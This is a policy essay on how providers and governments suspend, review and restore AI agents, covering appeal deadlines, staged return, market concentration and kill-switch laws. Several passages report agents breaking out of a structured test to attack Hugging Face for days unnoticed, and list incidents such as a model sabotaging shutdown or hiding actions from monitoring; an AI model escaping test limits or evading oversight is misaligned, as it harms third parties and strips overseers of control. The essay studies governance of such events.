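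The provider should then choose the narrowest measure that works. Narrow measures can work well even for physical machines. When the American road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their steering software, the company sent an update that added restrictions and driver-monitoring alerts, and every car stayed on the road. For agents, Perez suggests delaying certain actions before they become irreversible, such as a transfer before it settles. If the bookkeeping agent's payments waited an hour for approval, a thief would find it harder to get the money out, and the agent could keep entering invoices.

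Sometimes a provider has to suspend an agent immediately. Constitution Annotated notes that the government can act without notice in rare emergencies, if a full hearing follows. How soon the hearing must follow depends on the loss. The Supreme Court accepted a 27-day wait for a driver contesting a $134.50 towing fee, because the city could make up for the delay by paying interest. It also accepted a 90-day wait for a decision about a suspended bank official under criminal indictment. A business that uses an agent to run its payroll can't wait nearly that long. When a business depends on its agents every day, the provider should probably aim to review a suspension within a few hours.

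A deadline needs a consequence, or the provider can ignore it. Perez proposes that government orders to stop an agent should expire after a short period unless officials renew them on fresh evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, is weaker. A company could seek reconsideration of an order within 48 hours and get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force meanwhile and have no expiry date. A provider could apply Perez's stricter rule to itself, so that an automatic suspension of a business would lapse after, say, 12 hours unless a person renewed it and recorded why. Some fraudsters would regain access when reviewers fell behind, but the provider would have a strong reason to hire enough reviewers.

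The reviewer should not have taken part in the original decision, and should see the customer's reply as well as the flagged material. Anthropic sends appeals to its Safeguards team, but it publishes no deadline for a decision and doesn't promise a new reviewer. A colleague may still be reluctant to overrule the first decision, but that's better than having the same person review it again. It is harder to say whether the reviewer should work for the company at all, because that depends on who should have the final decision.

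Letting the customer export its data is one of the easiest safeguards to offer. The provider doesn't have to decide who is right, and the export can greatly reduce *L*, because a bookkeeper with the ledgers can do urgent work by hand. The provider may have to hold back stolen files or malware, but it can usually release the rest.

Finally, the customer needs to know what would get the agent running again. An instruction like "Replace the stolen key and confirm these three payments" is more useful than "Comply with our policies" because the customer can act on it the same day.

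### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

Aviation has a well-developed way of returning a dangerous machine to service. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model on 13 March 2019, before it knew the cause. Its order cited "some similarities" between the crashes that called for further investigation (FAA, 2019). The order took effect immediately, but planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The equivalent for an agent would be finishing a payment it had already begun.

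The Boeing 737 MAX's return to service took 20 months. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes how the agency and several review panels identified seven safety issues. Engineers tested new software for failures, pilots from four airlines tried it, and the agency audited how Boeing had written it. A certification flight followed in the summer of 2020. The FAA also asked the public to comment on the design changes and worked with regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe to check the proposed pilot training. A separate board of experts who had not worked on the plane's original certification reviewed the fixes, though some of them came from the FAA, so the board was not fully independent of the agency.

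The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, but airlines had to meet several conditions before flying the planes again. FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) lists the work required on each American plane, which included new software, wiring changes, a sensor test and a trial flight. FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) also required pilot training and maintenance. Inspectors would individually check each plane Boeing had built during the grounding. The FAA had waited for evidence that the danger was gone, but not for the investigation of the second crash to finish.

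A provider could restore a suspended payroll agent in similar stages. It might first let the agent read invoices and calculate wages without access to the bank. After the practice replaced its passwords and corrected the suspicious records, the agent could prepare payments for a person to approve. It could then make small payments alone, and regain full access after two payrolls without a problem. At each stage, the practice would know what it had to show and who would check it. Customers would get some of the service back early, and a mistake by the reviewer would do less damage.

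The comparison has limits. The grounded planes shared a design, so one set of repairs could serve the whole fleet, but two suspended agents may share only a provider. Airlines could also use other aircraft. A bookkeeper shouldn't face 20 months of tests over a false positive. If the flag was wrong, the provider should restore everything at once. Staged return makes sense when there was a real problem, or when the reviewer still can't tell whether there was one.

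### Who should be heard?

The operator should have the fullest hearing, because it faces the accusation and usually has the records to answer it. But its clients have useful evidence too, mostly about *L*. The bakery can explain that 30 people won't be paid on Friday, which the provider can't see from the practice's account. The Carnegie Endowment recommends that cloud providers let end users, as well as customers, challenge the removal of content. For agents, that could mean a public form where a client can report an urgent consequence or ask for its own data. The client wouldn't need to see the accusation, which might be false and do the practice serious damage.

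Clients most need the provider's help when the operator is guilty. A bookkeeper caught stealing, for example, has little interest in helping clients recover their ledgers and may not even tell them why the service has stopped. The provider often doesn't know who the clients are, so it could require business operators to keep a list of client contacts, which it would use only after a suspension.

People harmed by the agent may know more than anyone about *p* and *H*. An employee whose wages went to a stranger's account can show that the danger is real, even if they have never heard of the model provider. But in nearly all the AI rules Perez surveyed, the knowledge that counts towards a stop comes from the regulated company.

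Other industries let outsiders raise concerns without giving them the final decision. After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit could order one. Similarly, anyone could report a harmful agent, but the provider would have to judge the evidence. Otherwise, a competitor could shut down the bookkeeping practice with an invented complaint.

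A person who reports harm should at least get an answer. In 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station. The alarm worked, but they saw no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. A victim who hears nothing from a provider may also do something drastic, or give up. American law already sets a deadline for one kind of complaint. When someone makes a valid request, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images of that person published without consent.

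Victims should also be able to submit evidence before an agent regains its full powers, much as the public could comment on Boeing's changes. Victims shouldn't have a veto, since some will want the agent gone even after the operator has fixed the problem.

### Would notice warn abusers?

In serious cases, a provider has good reason to suspend an agent before giving notice, because notice could warn a fraudster. Once the agent has stopped, though, naming the rule the provider suspects was broken reveals little.

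A provider has a better reason for secrecy when it is watching one account to find others run by the same hacking group, or when the police have asked it to wait. In those cases, it could block the dangerous actions and delay the explanation for a fixed period if someone outside the investigation approves. If it also conceals its detection methods, the independent reviewer should see all the evidence and test it especially hard, because the customer can't.

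### Can people review so many cases?

No provider could give every ban a careful hearing. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, and spending 20 minutes on each would take roughly 3,700 full-time staff. But it received only about 2,200 appeals a day, which about 130 people could handle at the same pace. Anthropic could easily afford to review every appeal, even if difficult cases take much longer and better notices lead more people to appeal.

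Providers can also prioritize human review for cases where a mistaken suspension would do the most harm. An automatic ban is usually fine for a throwaway account opened an hour ago, because its owner loses almost nothing. A customer who has paid their bills for two years and runs agents for forty businesses deserves a human decision before suspension, or very soon after it in an emergency. Some fraudsters will buy reputable-looking accounts to get this treatment, but that makes fraud more expensive. When one faulty detector has flagged thousands of customers, a reviewer can restore all their accounts together instead of reading thousands of appeals.

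Ranking cases by financial loss favours businesses over people who use an agent for something that matters only to them. Constitution Annotated notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes valued the chance to defend oneself even when it wouldn't change the result. A student with a free account should therefore be able to get an answer from a person, though it may reasonably take a few days longer than the freight broker's.

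## Does this power concentrate control in a few companies?

A fair procedure matters most to a customer who has no alternative provider. The freight broker could get around a bad suspension overnight if many providers offered similar models. Three companies collect about 95 per cent of what businesses spend on model access, and some of the largest cloud providers own part of a company whose models they sell. New enforcement duties could strengthen these companies further.

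### Who sells the computers and the models?

Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives each provider's share, using figures from the market research firm Synergy. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates what businesses spend on model APIs. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports which platform each of 162 companies mainly uses to build its agents.

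| Market | Largest | Second | Third | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | AWS 26% | Microsoft 19% | Google 16% | 61% |
| Business spending on model APIs, September 2026 | Anthropic 55% | OpenAI 31% | Google 9% | 95% |
| Main platform for building agents, August 2026 | OpenAI 33% | Google 24% | Anthropic 11% | 68% |

Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in making the company look successful. Its report draws on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*), so its findings may apply less well to other countries. Anthropic ranks third in Marshall's survey, but the same three companies lead in both.

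Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. On the figures above, cloud computing scores about 1,350, which makes it about as concentrated as a market with seven equal companies. Model access scores about 4,070, up from about 2,770 a year earlier, which puts it between markets with two and three equal companies.

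The cloud market has recently become slightly less concentrated. The three leaders' combined share rose from 61 to 63 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and has since fallen back to about 61. SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time in 2026, but both also develop models, so their entry does little to separate ownership of computing from ownership of models.

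Leading model providers can lose their position quickly. Google's share of API spending fell from 21 to 9 per cent in a year, and a Menlo partner whom 岳 cites thinks no company's lead is permanent. These shifts should reassure investors more than operators, because an operator whose agent is suspended needs another provider that same day.

### Amazon's overlapping roles

Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents it computers, sells its models and competes with it. By the end of June 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036. Anthropic called AWS its primary training and cloud provider when it announced the partnership's expansion. Amazon says more than 100,000 customers run Claude on AWS.

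Amazon can't outvote Anthropic's founders on most matters, because a company they own has 50.1 per cent of the votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing. Under the arrangements in the filing, a separate trust can also choose most of the directors. The $10 billion of shares Amazon bought in the second quarter of 2026 carry no votes, and contracts filed with the S-1 cap its stake at 12 per cent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

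Amazon's influence comes more from what Anthropic needs. Anthropic can't serve a model without computers, and it could replace a shareholder without votes far more easily than it could replace Amazon's data centres. It also relies on cloud companies for sales. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $7.8 billion, or 48 per cent of its revenue, through their marketplaces, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic's filing also names these companies as competitors.

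Amazon's roles as Anthropic's competitor, investor and reseller make it hard to judge its motives when it reports a problem. Rozenshtein notes that Amazon was reportedly the partner whose warning led to the June 2026 order against Fable 5. Amazon might have gained as a competitor if the government took a rival's best model off the market, but it also stood to lose as an investor and reseller. Fortune (2026) reports that it had booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter. Its financial interests probably weighed against giving the warning, and there is no public evidence that it acted in bad faith. Still, officials who receive such a warning should ask the sender to list its interests and have someone else repeat the test.

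Google has a similar mixture of roles. It holds a stake in Anthropic, supplies it with computing, resells Claude and sells its own Gemini models. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to buy at least $269 billion of computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue. A provider with revenue targets has more reason to be patient with a large customer who breaks its rules than with a small one. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether losing any particular customer would affect the funding.

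These links can leave an operator dependent on one company for both cloud computing and a model. If the freight broker runs its agents on AWS and buys Claude through the same AWS account, AWS can cut off both by suspending that account. Buying Claude directly from Anthropic would protect the broker from losing both in a billing dispute with AWS. It might not help in a large AWS outage, because Anthropic may be using Amazon's computers to answer the broker's requests.

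### How enforcement can favour large companies

Requiring providers to catch more abuse may reduce their number, because compliance can take a larger share of a small host's revenue. If a new law required every host to have someone available at all hours to answer reports of dangerous agents, each would need about five people to cover the 168 hours in a week, allowing for holidays. At $100,000 each, they would cost $500,000 a year, a tenth of the revenue of a host that takes in $5 million. AWS currently sells about $184 billion of services a year, so even a thousand times as many people would cost it only about 0.3 per cent of its sales.

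Small hosts might close, sell to larger ones, or turn away any customer who might create extra work. If a government exempted small hosts, abusers would move to them. A better rule would base the duty on what the customer does. A host renting thousands of advanced AI chips to one customer could afford to check who the customer is, while a host with a few hundred small websites could share an emergency desk with others of its size.

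Shared blocklists are another way for enforcement to spread. There is a good case for them, because a thief caught by one provider will often try another the same day, but they also spread mistakes. In a hypothetical example, two providers each wrongly suspend 1 in 100 honest businesses every year. If they decide independently, about 1 in 10,000 honest businesses loses access to both. If the second provider automatically copies half of the first one's suspensions, about 1 in 200 does, fifty times as many.

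Providers' decisions are never completely independent, since different companies may react to the same odd pattern or, as with Parler, the same bad publicity. A shared list would make such refusals faster and extend them to little-known customers. It would do less damage if providers shared specific evidence, such as a stolen card number or a piece of malware, and each made its own decision about the account. Entries should also expire, and a provider that reverses a suspension should have to tell everyone who received the original report.

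The third problem is that providers can learn their customers' business plans. In a know-your-customer check, a provider may ask a startup what it is building, who will use it and how much computing it expects to need. Those answers would be valuable to a competitor, and model providers increasingly compete with their customers by selling finished products. Menlo Ventures estimates that model providers' coding agents grew from a $1 billion business to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market reached $10 billion. Cursor, for example, bought models from OpenAI while competing with OpenAI's own Codex.

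Even without a questionnaire, a provider can see which customers are growing from the billing data it needs to charge them. But its product managers don't need to see customers' compliance answers, so the provider could keep those from anyone who designs or prices its own applications, and let an auditor check the access records. For sensitive projects, an outside firm could verify the customer and tell the provider only that the check succeeded. That firm would have to be trustworthy, and if every provider used the same one, it would become a chokepoint too.

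### Public services on private computers

Governments both regulate these companies and depend on them. Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* that people use cloud services to claim benefits, file taxes and make medical appointments. If a benefits office goes offline, people can't take their claims to a competing one.

Public bodies can also take a long time to replace a supplier. The Pentagon allowed itself up to six months to replace Claude. A town council that uses an agent to sort housing applications has far fewer engineers, so it might need just as long.

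A foreign public body has the added problem that its provider may have to obey a government the body can't vote out or easily sue. The June order, for example, covered a foreign ministry's staff even if the ministry had good relations with Washington and no connection with the supposed danger.

Providers' decisions can also affect what people in other countries can read and say. Nie and colleagues report that Google and Amazon stopped the messaging app Signal from using a technique called domain fronting in Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Domain fronting disguises traffic to a blocked service as traffic to another site on the same cloud, so a censor has to block both or neither. It works best on a very large cloud, because few governments want to block so many other businesses to stop one app. The companies' size therefore protected Signal's users until the companies stopped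 allowing the technique.

A public body can reduce its exposure by keeping a recent copy of its records outside the provider's control and practising doing essential work by hand. A benefits office, for example, might prepare to repeat last month's payments if the agent that calculates new ones stops. Some people would get slightly the wrong amount, but they could still buy food.

### Making it easier to leave

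The European Data Act gives customers a right to switch clouds, but a program written for one provider's storage and databases may need months of work before it runs on another's. Customers have much less to rewrite when two clouds accept the same instructions. In his defence of Amazon's decision about Parler, Techdirt's Mike Masnick mentioned that Oracle advertised how easily customers could move to it from AWS, which was possible because Oracle had copied AWS's API.

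Price can also keep customers with one provider. Nie and colleagues note that cloud providers give discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount. A business that has promised to spend $1 million with one provider won't readily pay for a second one as a backup. Even Anthropic, with $16.3 billion of revenue in six months, has committed to AWS for ten years.

In July 2025 an inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. It found that less than 1 per cent of customers switched provider each year, and was concerned about fees for moving data, technical obstacles to switching, and Microsoft's licensing of its software for use on rival clouds. It recommended that the authority consider using its newer powers to set rules for AWS and Microsoft individually. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating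 whether AWS and Microsoft's cloud, Azure, should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, although neither met the law's usual size thresholds. It also opened a separate investigation into whether that law suits cloud computing at all. New rules could change the cost of moving, so customers planning a move may want to check what both authorities have decided since.

Such inquiries mainly help customers who have time to leave. Lower data transfer fees help a business that is planning a move, but they do little for one whose provider has already locked its account, unless the rules also require the provider to release the customer's data. A competition authority could reasonably treat that release as part of the right to switch.

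Changing models is easier in one respect, since a program can exchange text with any of them. OpenRouter, for example, offers models from dozens of companies through a single API. But two models can record the same invoice differently, so the bookkeeping practice would need to run several hundred old invoices through the second model and compare the entries before trusting it with a client's money. It should do this while the first model still works, and repeat the test when either provider changes its model.

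Many companies already have a second supplier of some kind. Of 45 companies in Marshall's survey that used Anthropic's agent platform, only 17 called it their main one. The others may still be unable to move everything to their main platform in an emergency. A second account helps only if it has enough capacity, the right passwords and a tested copy of the program, and if it doesn't depend on the same cloud as the first. For a six-person practice, the most sensible backup may be one that handles payroll but not receipts, which can wait until Monday.

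### Models that nobody can withdraw

The developer of an open-weight model can stop releasing new versions, but it can't recall the copies that people have downloaded, and those keep working. Other companies can also host the model. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) counts 131 companies running models on its marketplace, often with several offering the same one. If one of them closes an operator's account, the operator can keep using the same model elsewhere, without having to test a different one.

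On OpenRouter, open models' share of tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers measure use, rose from 31 per cent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 per cent by late November 2026. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. But OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to shop around. Menlo Ventures found that among American businesses, open models had 19 per cent of use and only 4 per cent of spending.

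The difference between use and spending comes largely from price. According to Menlo's figures, as reported by 岳, the average open model costs about $0.13 per million tokens and the average closed one about $0.70. An operator could therefore keep an open model as a spare without spending much. But businesses still pay about five times as much for closed models, which suggests they find them better for at least some work.

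The market for open-weight models is also concentrated. Chinese companies receive 89 per cent of what American businesses spend on these models, and one model family, Moonshot AI's Kimi, accounts for 61 per cent. If those companies stopped publishing their models, or a government banned their use, operators would still have working copies, but the copies would gradually become outdated. Most operators would also still rent their computers, so a cloud provider could shut down the server a model runs on even if nobody could withdraw the model itself.

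Governments could provide some of those computers. A public data centre might reserve capacity for universities, local councils and small businesses, and run open-weight models on it. One legal advantage in the United States is that a public cloud, like the city-owned utility in Memphis, would probably have to hear its customers before cutting them off.

A public computing service would also be expensive. According to Nie and colleagues, a single very large data centre can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Anthropic's $269 billion of commitments gives a sense of how much leading AI companies must spend to keep their position. A modest public service could still keep a benefits office running without training a leading model. The greater worry is political, because an official who can't lawfully order a private host to drop a critic might find it easier to deliberately mislay the critic's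 application for public computing. The service would need published rules for allocating its capacity, and someone outside the ministry to hear complaints.

### Should providers have to serve everyone?

Nie and colleagues want to go further and regulate cloud computing like electricity. State utility commissions would require providers to publish their prices, treat customers alike and make their systems work together. Their main precedent is the railways. Before regulation, American railways secretly gave Standard Oil rebates of up to 50 per cent while small businesses and farmers paid the full price. The railways also charged more per mile for short local journeys. Public rates and standard accounts made the rebates much harder to hide.

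The comparison with utilities works fairly well for basic computing. A provider can measure processor hours much as an electricity company measures kilowatt-hours, and it doesn't need to know what the customer thinks. Nie and colleagues contrast this with search engines and social networks, which choose different results for each user. Attempts to treat these services as utilities have met legal challenges.

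Equal-access rules are harder to apply to a model because its developer decides how it answers, which requests it refuses and when to replace it. A commission could require a provider to sell access to two competing bookkeeping practices on the same terms. But it couldn't sensibly require the model to give every customer the same help, because a hospital's security team may need information that the provider should withhold from an anonymous new account.

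There is also an economic objection to regulating cloud providers as utilities. Utility law grew up around companies whose customers had no alternative, such as the owner of the only electricity cable in the street, but AWS has 26 per cent of its market. If regulators set prices and approve new services, established providers may handle the paperwork more easily than new ones, and the law could preserve the concentration that justified it. A narrower rule would cover only cut-offs by providers above a certain size and leave prices to the market.

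Even a narrow duty to serve all lawful customers would require someone to decide which customers are lawful. A fraudster won't admit to fraud, and a court may take a year to establish it. If the provider had to serve the account until then, the duty would let the fraudster keep stealing from people. The duty would also cover some customers who do great harm within the law. Cloudflare, for example, might have had to keep protecting 8chan after the El Paso shooting.

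An electricity company can disconnect a house with dangerous wiring, and a cloud provider's duty to serve would need a similar exception. The exception could let the provider suspend an agent immediately on specific evidence of serious harm, subject to a prompt review. The duty would then mainly stop a provider from dropping a lawful customer because the customer was unpopular or competed with it. Much would depend on how strictly reviewers interpreted "serious".

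Masnick would probably dislike even this version. He compared a host to a landlord who doesn't want a troublesome tenant. The comparison is persuasive when there are many landlords, but three companies take 95 per cent of the spending on models, so an operator cut off by two of them has few alternatives left.

### What a chokepoint can stop

The best argument for leaving some concentration in place is that it lets people stop something dangerous. When the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June, Fable 5 was offline the same evening. Officials may have been wrong about the danger, but the next warning could concern a model that does help people build weapons. If 131 companies were running that model, officials would have to find and persuade all of them, and would still miss the copies on private machines.

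This advantage is real for the newest closed models but much weaker for everything else, because abusers don't choose suppliers by market share. A fraudster who needs convincing emails can use whichever adequate model has the fewest checks. Even if a few companies control 95 per cent of business spending, the fraudster can use a model from the remaining 5 per cent if it writes good emails.

The advantage may also be temporary. OpenRouter observed that at the start of 2026, only a few companies had models that could work well as autonomous agents. During the year, open-weight models caught up enough to take over most of the use on its marketplace. A chokepoint on a new ability may therefore last months, not decades. That could be long enough to repair the software a model has learned to attack, but the chokepoint is only worth having if someone uses the time to make the repairs.

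Concentration also makes it easier to cut off access for bad reasons. An official who wants to silence a critic can pressure three companies more easily than 131, and a provider can cut off a competitor as easily as a customer it discovers building a weapon. Losing the ability to cut off access would be most dangerous for the few models that can do exceptional harm. For a rented server running payroll, the public would probably lose little if the customer had ten good alternatives.

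## Who should make the decision?

No single decision-maker suits every cut-off. The company that can stop an agent fastest often has a commercial interest in the outcome, while a judge without that interest may rule too late to prevent the damage. The table compares five possible decision-makers.

| Candidate | Speed | Knowledge | Independence | Reviewability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | Seconds to hours | Good on its own logs, poor on the customer's business | Weak, because it may profit either way | Weak: its contract and its own appeals staff | Its own service |
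| Court | Usually days to months | Whatever the two sides present | Strong | Strong: public reasons and an appeal | Anyone under its jurisdiction |
| Regulator with emergency powers | Hours, if it knows whom to order | Mostly borrowed from companies | Free of the provider's interests, but exposed to politics | Depends on the statute | Potentially every provider in the country |
| Independent review body | Hours to weeks | Good, if companies must show it the evidence | Strong, if its funding is separate | Depends on its rules | Companies that agree to it, unless a law adds the rest |
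| The agent's operator | Seconds, if someone is watching | Best on what the agent is for, poor on the model | Weak, because it needs the agent's work | Weak | Its own agents |

### Providers as public enforcers

Providers can already stop agents, so governments could tell them when to do so. Heim and colleagues proposed this in 2024 for companies that rent out computing power, which would have four roles. As securers, they would protect AI models from theft. As record keepers, they would track how much computing power each customer uses. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and other details, such as whether a model has any licence it needs. As enforcers, they would restrict customers who break the rules, or disable a system that is spreading like a computer worm. Airlines already do something similar when they maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities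 and refuse boarding.

In this scheme the provider takes steps defined in advance, and a regulator can investigate the customer. That partly answers the complaint in Security Boulevard's *AI governance by terms of service is not governance at all* (2026) that a company can amend, waive or selectively enforce its own terms with little court oversight. But the provider would still be judging its customers, some of whom may compete with it, so someone else would have to hear appeals. The proposal also covers only customers with enough computing power to develop or run the most advanced models, so it would not apply to the bookkeeping practice.

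The record-keeping and verification roles came closest to becoming law. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed know-your-customer checks for the largest users of computing power, modelled on those banks make. That October, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024. According to Lu, each report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment and internet address. Heim and colleagues wanted to add American customers so that the government could see domestic risks as well.

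Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The draft rule kept part of its legal basis because it also rested on an order from Trump's first term. But the wider scheme, in which providers would act as enforcers, remains a proposal.

Lu's constitutional objections concern what a government may require a provider to inspect. One is that a provider that searches files for the government may become its agent under the Fourth Amendment. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it searched for images of child sexual abuse, because the law required it to report such images but not to look for them. Lu thinks the 2024 draft rule would similarly have survived a Fourth Amendment challenge, because it required providers to report only what they knew. A rule that required them to inspect training data might not survive one.

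Two appeals courts have held that officials went too far by opening material without a warrant when software had flagged it but no employee had viewed it. Two others have disagreed. If a provider forwarded thousands of automatic alerts, officials in some parts of the country might need a warrant before examining the data behind them.

Lu's First Amendment objection is about encryption. The large cloud providers let customers encrypt data so that the provider can't read it, even while it is being processed. A duty to inspect that data could force the provider to write a tool that defeats its own protection. Lu argues that this would probably be compelled speech, because code is expression. This objection is easier to dispute than the privacy argument, because a decryption tool performs a function and expresses very little.

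Lu accepts that governments can require objective figures such as processing power and training time. Heim and colleagues rely largely on the same kind of information, so the two positions conflict mainly when a regulator wants to know what is in a customer's code or data.

### An attack in progress

Suppose a thief takes over the bookkeeping practice's server late on a Friday and uses the agent to send clients' money abroad. The practice has the clearest right to stop its own agent, but all six of its people may be asleep. If the model provider notices the theft, it should block the agent without asking anybody.

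A court would probably be too slow to cut off an attacking agent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for five days, while Parler got its ruling ten days after suing AWS, and Anthropic waited 17 days for the March ruling against the government's ban (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI*). Judges can issue temporary orders sooner, but the victim first has to name a defendant, and Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were.

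A provider's speed is useful only if its staff understand what they are seeing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Someone else therefore needs the power to step in when the provider doesn't.

The EU's AI Act gives the first duty to suspend a high-risk system to the organisation using it. Under Article 26(5), that organisation must suspend the system if there is reason to think it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used according to the instructions. The organisation does not need approval, but it must inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority. The authority can restrict or recall a system, but no public body can operate the "stop" button that the Act requires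 high-risk systems to have.

Perez sees two weaknesses in this duty. The provider writes the instructions, and the operator has no independent way to find risks in a model it can't inspect. The operator can stop only its own use of the system, which keeps running for everyone else. The bookkeeping practice probably wouldn't have this duty, since keeping ledgers is unlikely to count as high-risk.

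Of the forty instruments in Perez's survey, the EU's AI Act is one of only seven with binding stop requirements. The others are a Californian law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the AI Act, Vietnam's law and the older Korean act provide for stopping a system that is already running. Vietnam's law assigns responsibility most completely. After a serious incident, companies must fix, suspend or recall the system, and officials can also order a suspension. But none of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate several stops, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

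The older Korean act lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", which wouldn't cover the theft of money. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that the power would work even in a life-threatening emergency, because it belongs to the whole central government and no dedicated institution supports it. The act also doesn't require companies to build the shutdown function, which the science minister can only recommend. The provision dates from 2020, and Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement it.

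In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give this kind of power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It covers companies that sell access to a model developed with more than $100 million of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use, cut off all users, or shut the model down.

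The Secretary could order any of these steps only after a defined incident and after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Such incidents would include a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, as well as unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage. A company that disobeyed an order would risk penalties of up to $20 million a day.

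The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the bill would treat no reply within five days as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

It's unclear whether the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes conduct during structured testing and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents had broken out, but nobody should have to settle that question during an attack. As currently written, the bill also wouldn't affect open-weight models, as Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledged in an article his office republished.

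Perez would let a regulator act earlier and at a lower level. The regulator could order cloud providers, model hosts and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to interrupt specified activity when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. This power would be particularly useful against an agent that moves from one host to another. Each order would have to limit disruption to other customers and state the conditions for restarting the activity.

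A plan drawn up before the agent went into service would bind all the companies needed to stop it. They would also need a way to verify stop orders without interference from the agent, because a forged order could shut down a business. This preparation makes sense for an agent that helps run a power station, but it would be a lot of paperwork for a firm of six bookkeepers, which might benefit more from a cloud provider that answers the phone at night.

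### A disputed breach of terms

After a provider pauses an agent, there is usually time to review whether the pause was justified. Suppose the model provider thinks the freight broker's emails are spam, but the broker insists that the drivers asked for them. The provider can read the emails, and the broker knows who signed up. Neither should have the final say, because the provider would be reviewing its own decision and the broker wants its agent back.

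A court is impartial and can rule even against the government, as Judge Lin did over the ban on Anthropic. Anthropic could afford to sue, but the broker's contract caps damages, so the broker might spend more on lawyers than it could win. Courts are therefore more useful as a last resort than as the usual place to contest a suspension.

A regulator would be a poor judge of everyday disputes too, because officials handling thousands of spam complaints would have less time for emergencies. They could be more useful by setting minimum standards for whoever hears the appeals.

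An independent review body fits this case best, if it can do more than advise. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that outside evaluators of AI laboratories can look and warn but can't stop anything. They propose a supervisor that has the authority to stop a project and that the company neither pays nor controls. They are writing about the development and use of powerful AI, but a provider's customers have a similar problem, because a reviewer who could only recommend restoring the broker's account would leave the decision with the provider.

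Providers could agree by contract to let a review body order accounts restored, without waiting for a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks being supervised and later became binding by statute. They would want any such promise to come with a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and evidence that someone has used or tested the power. The number might be how many accounts the body ordered providers to restore and how many hours each restoration took.

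Funding is harder, because a reviewer that each provider chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. For the testing of advanced models, Anthropic (2026) suggests pooling the funding and assigning evaluators at random, so that companies can't choose lenient ones. Both ideas would probably work for appeals too.

### A model thought too dangerous to offer

Withholding a model affects every potential customer, including those who would use it harmlessly. The developer usually knows the model best. Perez recounts that in August 2026 OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments.

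A company that expects to earn billions from a model shouldn't be the only judge of its safety. A cautious company may also lose customers to a less cautious one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks for delaying or withholding dangerous models, but Perez found that none of these frameworks provides for halting a model already in use.

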